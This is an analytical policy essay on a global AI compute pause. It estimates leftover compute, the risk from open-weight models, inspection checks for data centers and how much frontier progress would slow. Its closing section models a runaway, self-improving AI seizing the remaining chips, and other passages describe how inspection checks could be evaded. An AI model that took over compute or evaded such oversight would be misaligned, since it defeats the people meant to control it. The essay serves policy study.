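The world has about 30 million H100-equivalents of AI compute today, so a 90 percent cut would leave about 3 million running in permitted, unregistered and hidden sites. Phones, PCs and gaming cards would keep working too. All of this hardware could run any AI model its owner had already downloaded.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download. The best open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company put the files on the website Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). They total roughly 1.5 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about a day and a half to download at 100 megabits a second. Hugging Face could delete its copy during a pause, but not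 the copies that other people have made. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't switch it off or see who is using it.

Governments could forbid cloud companies from offering such a model, and the draft treaty would limit how much further anyone could train it. Beyond that, governments can only restrict the hardware it runs on.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloaded models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

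Other measurements show a wider gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. If a closed model caused the alarm, governments might have between three and ten months before people could download a similar model.

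### The hardware for the best open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than the graphics cards in a home computer provide.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is the same size, and people have run it on several kinds of hardware. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia B300 chips, which together are about as fast as 20 H100s, or 16 of the older B200s. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. A user who posted results on Moonshot AI's page for the model ran it on just 16 H200s, which are as fast as H100s but have more memory.

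The draft treaty would require owners to register all of these machines. The 16 H200s are just within its limit on computing speed, but their 2,256 gigabytes of memory are well over its limit of 1,280. MIRI added the memory limit to hinder training across scattered sites, but it also happens to cover the hardware needed to run the best open-weight model.

The treaty's registration rule doesn't cover all the hardware that can run the next best model, Amazon's Ergo. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at eight bits each, so the owner of 16 H100s could run a model about six months behind the frontier without registering anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro would also fit if somebody compressed it to three bits per parameter, with some loss of quality. An ordinary server with two terabytes of system memory, which the treaty doesn't count, could also hold the model but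 would probably produce only a few tokens a second.

### How many users and agents

The number of people a cluster can serve depends heavily on how well its chips suit the model. The user with 16 H200s got a total of 147 tokens a second across 54 simultaneous requests, or about 9 per H100-equivalent. That setup wasn't tuned for speed and hadn't reached its limit. vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's GB300s at high load. Each GB300 is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so that is about 800 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, though the figure may include text the model reads as well as text it writes.

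Suppose that an average user needs 10,000 tokens a day, including the model's reasoning, and that an agent working day and night produces 20 tokens a second. Then:

*users = tokens per second × 86,400 ÷ 10,000*

*agents = tokens per second ÷ 20*

| Hardware | Speed | Tokens per second | Users | Continuous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | Slow | 147 | 1,300 | 7 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Fast | 12,800 | 110,000 | 640 |
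| 2 million H100-equivalents | Slow | 18 million | 160 million | 920,000 |
| 2 million H100-equivalents | Fast | 1.6 billion | 14 billion | 80 million |

A 90 percent cut would have left two million at the end of 2025 and would leave three million today.

OpenAI's usage suggests that the true figure is between the slow and fast ones. The company had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for serving users at the end of 2025, and it now has around a billion users. At that ratio, 16 H100-equivalents would serve about 18,000 people and 2 million would serve 2.3 billion, though many of those people would be light users.

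A 90 percent cut could therefore leave enough compute for most people who use chatbots, if chatbots took priority over other uses of the chips. That would limit the disruption from a pause, but so much remaining compute also undermines Buterin's hope that a cut would weaken a runaway AI. Such an AI could still run millions of copies of itself if it controlled the remaining chips.

### Shutting down or only forbidding training

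Governments could forbid only training and let data centers keep running existing models, as the draft treaty mostly would. This selective pause would avoid much of the economic damage. A 90 percent cut might cost roughly $1 trillion in its first year, including about $645 billion in lost AI services.

Letting some chips keep running would also be much harder to check than a full shutdown. Inspectors would have to know which model those chips are running and whether that work uses nearly all of their capacity. They would also have to make sure nothing useful for training leaves the site unnoticed.

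The simplest safeguard is to slow the connections between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Serving text takes so little data that a rack with about 100 H100-equivalents could probably manage on 100 kilobytes a second. At that speed, sending one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters would take six months. Each rack could still serve the model, which fits inside a single rack, but the racks couldn't train a large model together in the usual way.

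Slow connections alone are unlikely to be enough, however, because DiLoCo, compression and reinforcement learning all reduce the need for fast ones. Inspectors would probably need at least one of these stronger checks as well:

| Check | What inspectors would do | Standard needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning outputs | Repeat a sample of the site's answers with the declared model and compare the results | Less than 0.01 percent of output unexplained |
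| Accounting for capacity | Compare the declared work with what the chips could have done, or confirm that approved data fills their memory | More than 95 percent of computation explained |
| Wiping memory | Erase everything on the chips, then reload only the approved model | A wipe every few minutes |

Rerunning outputs is hard because chips don't always give the same result. Prototypes have to tolerate differences in about 1 percent of output, a hundred times more than is acceptable. Wiping memory may be impractical, since chips contain some memory that inspectors can't easily examine, and a small amount of leftover data could preserve forbidden work.

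Meeting any one of these standards would probably hold back training for at least a year with current methods, while developers looked for ways around it. That would cover much or all of Buterin's pause. But no published demonstration appears to have met them. The first two checks look feasible with about a year's preparation, which is another reason to prepare before an emergency.

The 95 percent standard makes sense if a developer might already be hiding 5 percent of its chips, because leaving another 5 percent unexplained would only double the amount unaccounted for. The standard is quite loose for the world as a whole. If governments left all 30 million H100-equivalents on, the unexplained 5 percent would be 1.5 million. A single project with that much compute could train models well beyond the frontier within two years, even if methods didn't improve. If governments first switched off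 90 percent of the chips and applied the same check to the rest, 150,000 would be unexplained, which is still enough to match the largest models of mid-2026.

Those chips would belong to many owners, few of whom could pool them unnoticed. But the numbers are a strong reason to combine the two approaches by shutting down most sites and applying selective rules to the few that stay on. Inspectors could then focus their most demanding checks on perhaps a few dozen large sites.

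### When running a model is part of training one

All of these checks assume that training and inference are different activities. They are becoming harder to separate.

Moonshot AI narrowed its gap with the best closed models without training a new model from scratch. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind them when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

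During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is updated based on the results. The attempts are inference, so they can run on the same chips and software that serve customers. vLLM, for instance, already supports running these attempts for Kimi K3. A developer could run them at declared data centers and use a small hidden cluster only to update the model. Restricting training at the declared sites would do little to stop this unless inspectors could also tell that the sites were running an unapproved model.

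Training data is a harder problem. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and an approved model can write it. If inspectors rerun a sample of that text, they will find that it came from the approved model, as the owner declared, but they won't learn what anyone plans to do with it.

Some AI research could also continue during a pause, because the work a model does on it would count as inference. Moonshot AI describes a test in which K3.1 Pro improved a program that controls a simulated human body. The model analyzed the results of its own experiments, diagnosed what had gone wrong and tried again, until a figure that used to collapse within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. A model that can do this can probably do some of the same work for a training method.

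Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They designed their treaty for models that couldn't yet contribute much to AI research. More capable models would need controls on inference too. AI companies already monitor some conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this monitoring is. Extending it to every request that might help AI research would mean reading a lot of private work, including that of ordinary programmers.

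Governments could avoid some of this by approving only older models. Inspectors would already need to know which model a site is running, so they could keep a list of versions that had been in use for some time without causing serious harm. Open-weight models would suit this well because inspectors could get their own copies to rerun outputs. Users would lose some months of progress but keep most of what they had. An approved list works less well if the older models can already do useful AI research. A pause that began during an intelligence explosion might also give the models time to find ways around the checks. A full shutdown would then be much safer.

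### Who would get the remaining compute

Buterin doesn't say who would get the 1 to 10 percent of compute that his pause would leave running. His weekly signatures couldn't keep only a hospital's chips running. The international bodies could instead sign for all chips in one week out of ten. That would cut the world's chip-hours by 90 percent, but a company with a million H100-equivalents would still get about five weeks of computing a year, enough to repeat one of the largest training runs of mid-2026.

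The draft treaty is more flexible. Its exceptions to the limits on training could cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, although either the United States or China could veto them. The technical body could also adapt inspections to each site, using more automatic monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access at military and intelligence data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might find this unfair. But their treaty lets most chips stay on, so nobody would have to decide whether a hospital's request matters more than a laboratory's.

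Power companies face a similar decision when electricity runs short, and they usually protect hospitals and emergency services. Hospitals would be fairly easy to protect in a compute pause. If 40 million doctors and nurses each used 100,000 tokens a day, they would need about 58,000 H100-equivalents at the fast rate in the table above, or 2 percent of the 3 million left on. At a quarter of that rate, they would need 8 percent. Hospitals could share a few permitted sites over the internet, so governments wouldn't have to exempt every hospital that owns a server.

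Scientific computing is easier to schedule than medical computing because simulations and searches for new drugs can often wait until night. But scientists also train models, which makes their computing harder to supervise. Limiting the size of each training run would help, as would requiring scientists to use only approved methods.

Security is the most difficult case. Buterin wants to use the pause to build defenses against hacking. AI models could help by finding flaws in important software before criminals do, but the same work would produce a list of flaws that attackers could use. Governments would also be tempted to call almost any military project defensive. One safeguard would be to give the chips to organizations that repair widely used software, with inspectors from rival countries present, and to make armed forces apply for a share like other users.

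Auctioning the remaining compute would be simpler than judging all these claims, but it would favor advertisers and AI companies over public hospitals. Auctions might still work within a category, such as drug companies, once governments had decided how much each category would get.

Safety researchers would need to run the model that caused the alarm, and perhaps to train altered versions of it. If governments gave them a tenth of the remaining compute, they would have 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a new frontier model if the chips were in one cluster. Governments could reduce this risk by dividing the chips among several laboratories with slow connections between them, and by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve each training run.

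## How much frontier AI would slow

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold cut would return the stock to its level about two years earlier, and a hundredfold cut to its level about four years earlier. Growth may have slowed since. Companies had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and have perhaps 30 million now, which is closer to doubling each year. If the stock doubles each year, a tenfold cut would undo a little over three years of growth, and a hundredfold cut between six and seven. But the 30 million estimate is rough enough that the stock may still be tripling each year.

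A cut takes away chips but leaves the models, methods and data that developers already have, so none of these figures measures how much progress the world would lose. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer sent back to the chips it had two years ago could get nine times as much out of each one as it did then. But the stock of chips would normally have kept growing. If it triples each year, a tenfold cut leaves developers with a ninetieth of the compute they would otherwise have had by the end of a two-year pause, though they then get the machines back.

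### Where progress comes from

Developers improve frontier models by training them with more compute, using better algorithms, letting them reason for longer and giving them better data. A pause would affect these four methods very differently.

Bigger training runs would mostly stop, since nobody can keep increasing them fivefold a year after losing nine-tenths of their chips.

Longer reasoning has been a large source of progress, and because it uses inference, it would also shrink with the number of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training.

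People can write and check training examples without any AI chips, but developers could generate much less data by running models.

The main dispute is over how much a pause would slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The estimate shows how a company uses compute when it has plenty of chips, but not how much worse it would do with few.

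### Do better algorithms need big experiments?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the hardware and total FLOP used in the original paper's experiments. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. A quarter needed hardly any computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also argues that even the strictest hardware controls wouldn't stop it.

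Barnett's count includes only successful, published experiments, and it treats minor and major improvements equally. The hardware used for a typical innovation was also doubling every year, and will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028 if that continues. But Buterin's cut is far looser than a limit of eight chips per developer. Even a 99 percent cut would leave enough compute for 300 groups with 1,000 H100-equivalents each, if researchers got all of what remained.

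Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to expect a bigger slowdown. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to find out which changes were responsible. They swapped components of a small modern language model for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Together, all the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

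Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of increasing size with two designs: the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one. If that trend continues up to the size of a typical large run in 2023, the Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data gives a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct, and both produce much larger gains in large runs than in small ones.

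Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, and that developers with small clusters might not notice when a new method was good. However, the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Their analysis also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper looked for improvements of this kind in historical data and found their effect negligible.

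The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the Transformer is also on Barnett's list. Its inventors used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100, and all their experiments took about as much computation as an H100 does in a day. Most of the benefit came years later, when companies used the Transformer in enormous training runs. If other methods are similar, researchers could keep having good ideas during a pause but couldn't get the full benefit until it ended. They would then also have a backlog of ideas that nobody had tried at scale.

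### Replacing chips with people

Researchers who are short of chips can plan their experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for compute. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more compute per employee, compute and staff are good substitutes.

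Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. At 0, more of one input adds nothing without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimates differ because each chip-hour became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive.

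A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that compute and staff are equally important before the cut, and measure each as a share of its starting level:

*research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × staff^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after a 90 percent cut | After a 99 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46 percent | 35 percent |
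| 1 | 32 percent | 10 percent |
| 0 | 10 percent | 1 percent |

Neither estimate is strong. The higher one fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, which changes the result from good substitutes to poor ones. The lower one is nearly circular. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, in effect assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

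Another problem with relying on the higher estimate in 2026 is that AI now does some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. A compute cut would remove much of this AI labor as well as the experiments. If AI did all the work, a 90 percent cut would reduce both labor and experiments to a tenth, so research effort would also fall to a tenth, whatever the elasticity.

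### AI researchers with one chip

AI could also help researchers get more out of the chips they keep. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. On each of eight research tasks, a model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. The model had 40 hours of computing on the chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the study compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

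Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This suggests that a pause would slow research less than we would expect from the history of human researchers. If the trend continued, AI would become ten times as efficient in about ten months, enough to offset a 90 percent cut in compute on tasks like these.

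But the trend comes from a series of new models, and a pause would stop most of those. The efficiency figure also measures time saved on one chip, which is different from coping with the loss of nine chips out of ten, especially if an experiment needs all ten. And the 40 hours don't include the computing that the models used. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which the H100 accounts for about $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used. Most of the rest paid for running models, and the computing for that would also be scarce in a pause.

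The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is closer to real research, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. They found no wholly new idea among 540 of the models' final submissions, but the human experts had none either, so the tasks may not have called for one.

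Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI's ability to invent more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave AI agents a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a new training method, described in a paper the models had never seen. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on computing, but their best result achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement. This suggests that during a pause, AI would be better at refining known methods than at inventing one as important as the Transformer, though the test covered only one invention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar pattern in two other projects, where agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the research question.

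Such results may not last long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from their evaluations of public models that these abilities are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each one-point gain on an index of model ability made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on this index. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain over about 16 points, which is 9 percent a point and probably an overestimate. The figure is rising, however, so if a pause began a year or two from now, research might by then depend much less on new chips.

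### Three versions of a two-year pause

To turn this into a delay, suppose that without a pause the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives "effective compute", which grows 15-fold a year. A given gain can then be converted into months of normal progress:

*months of progress = 12 × ln(gain in effective compute) ÷ ln(15)*

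The scenarios below all start with a 90 percent cut.

In this scenario, developers lose nine-tenths of their chips and train for as long as before. Their algorithms still improve threefold a year, which might happen if small experiments are enough to keep finding improvements.

**If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute**, research runs at a tenth of its normal speed, as it would if its speed depended only on compute. This is close to a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), in which AI abilities improve in proportion to the growth of compute.

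**One actor pools the remaining compute.** A government or company gets all 3 million H100-equivalents left after the cut and uses a quarter of its computing for the year on one training run. Research runs at half speed.

| | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slowed in proportion | One actor pools the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in methods over two years | 9-fold | 1.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Best new model at the end, in effective compute (frontier at the start = 1) | 0.9 | 0.12 | 22 |
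| Months of frontier progress lost when the pause ends | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| Months still lost after restart, if chip production stopped | 14 | 23 | 10 for the pooler, 19 or more for others |
| Months still lost after restart, if compute caught up | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The last two rows apply once developers have trained new models on their restored chips. "Caught up" means they have as much compute as they would have had without the pause, which is the overhang that critics fear. They would still need some months to restart the machines and train on them, so a loss of zero is a little too low.

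In the first two scenarios, for two years nobody trains a model better than the existing ones. Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the length of the software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, two years of progress would take AI from tasks that take a person one working day to tasks that take about two weeks.

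How much of the delay remains after the pause depends mostly on whether chip factories kept running. If σ is 2.58, research during the pause runs at 46 percent of its normal speed and methods improve 2.7-fold. The frontier would then be about 20 months behind after restart if chip production had stopped, but only about 5 months behind if compute had caught up. Twenty months seems a reasonable central guess for a pause that also halts chip production.

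A 99 percent cut leaves the first scenario unchanged after restart and adds only about a month to the second. It matters much more when one actor holds all the remaining compute. With 300,000 H100-equivalents instead of 3 million, that actor would make only three or four months of progress in two years, even if research still ran at half speed.

Faster algorithmic progress would weaken the pause. If methods normally improve tenfold a year and the cut in chips doesn't slow that improvement, developers with a tenth of their chips could still train a model with ten times the effective compute of today's best. The frontier would advance by about seven months' worth of progress during the pause instead of none, and preventing any advance would require a 99 percent cut.

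All of these estimates in months are approximate. The calculation assumes that each source of progress is steady, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a single new design produced most of the gains they could explain. A similar discovery may or may not occur during a pause.

### Racing a runaway AI

Buterin also thinks a 10- to 100-fold cut in compute could decide the outcome of a fight with a runaway AI. In some ways, this is a better argument for the cut than delaying the next model.

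A runaway, self-improving AI needs chips to run experiments and the copies of itself that do the research. If it loses nine-tenths of the chips for each, its research effort falls to a tenth. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed of progress is proportional to that effort raised to a power no greater than 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The same progress would then take ten times as long if the power is 1, and about three times as long if it is one half.

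| Time the AI needs to reach a given level | Power of 1 | Power of one half |
|---|---|---|
| With all its compute | 6 months | 6 months |
| After a 90 percent cut | 5 years | 19 months |
| After a 99 percent cut | 50 years | 5 years |

Differences of this size could easily decide a contest that would otherwise last months. But the cut would mainly delay self-improvement. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how much each advance helps produce the next, which fewer chips wouldn't necessarily change. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, where anything above 1 means acceleration once AI does all the work. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether a shortage of compute would prevent this acceleration. With a 90 percent cut and a power of one half, the AI in the table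 would still reach the same point before a two-year pause ended.

The claim is weaker if the AI is already dangerous. A cut in compute leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so one copy that can break into a bank or design a virus could still do so. A staged shutdown might also take a day, so a contest that lasts hours could be over before most of the cut takes effect.

Buterin's argument also assumes that the AI loses about the same share of its chips as everyone else. Suppose it starts with a million H100-equivalents at one company. If governments switch those off and it can find only 10,000 elsewhere, it has lost 99 percent of its compute. But if it takes control of the 3 million that remain worldwide after a 90 percent cut, it has three times what it started with. A 99 percent cut would leave it at most 300,000.

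The people fighting a runaway AI would lose compute too. They would still have advantages that don't depend on AI chips, such as controlling power stations and being able to unplug machines by hand. But they would probably want their own AI to find software flaws faster than the runaway AI could exploit them. If defenders held nearly all of the 3 million permitted chips and the runaway AI had 10,000, they would have about 300 times as much compute. Before the cut, if the AI had controlled 1 million of the world's 30 million chips, they would have had at most 29 times as much.
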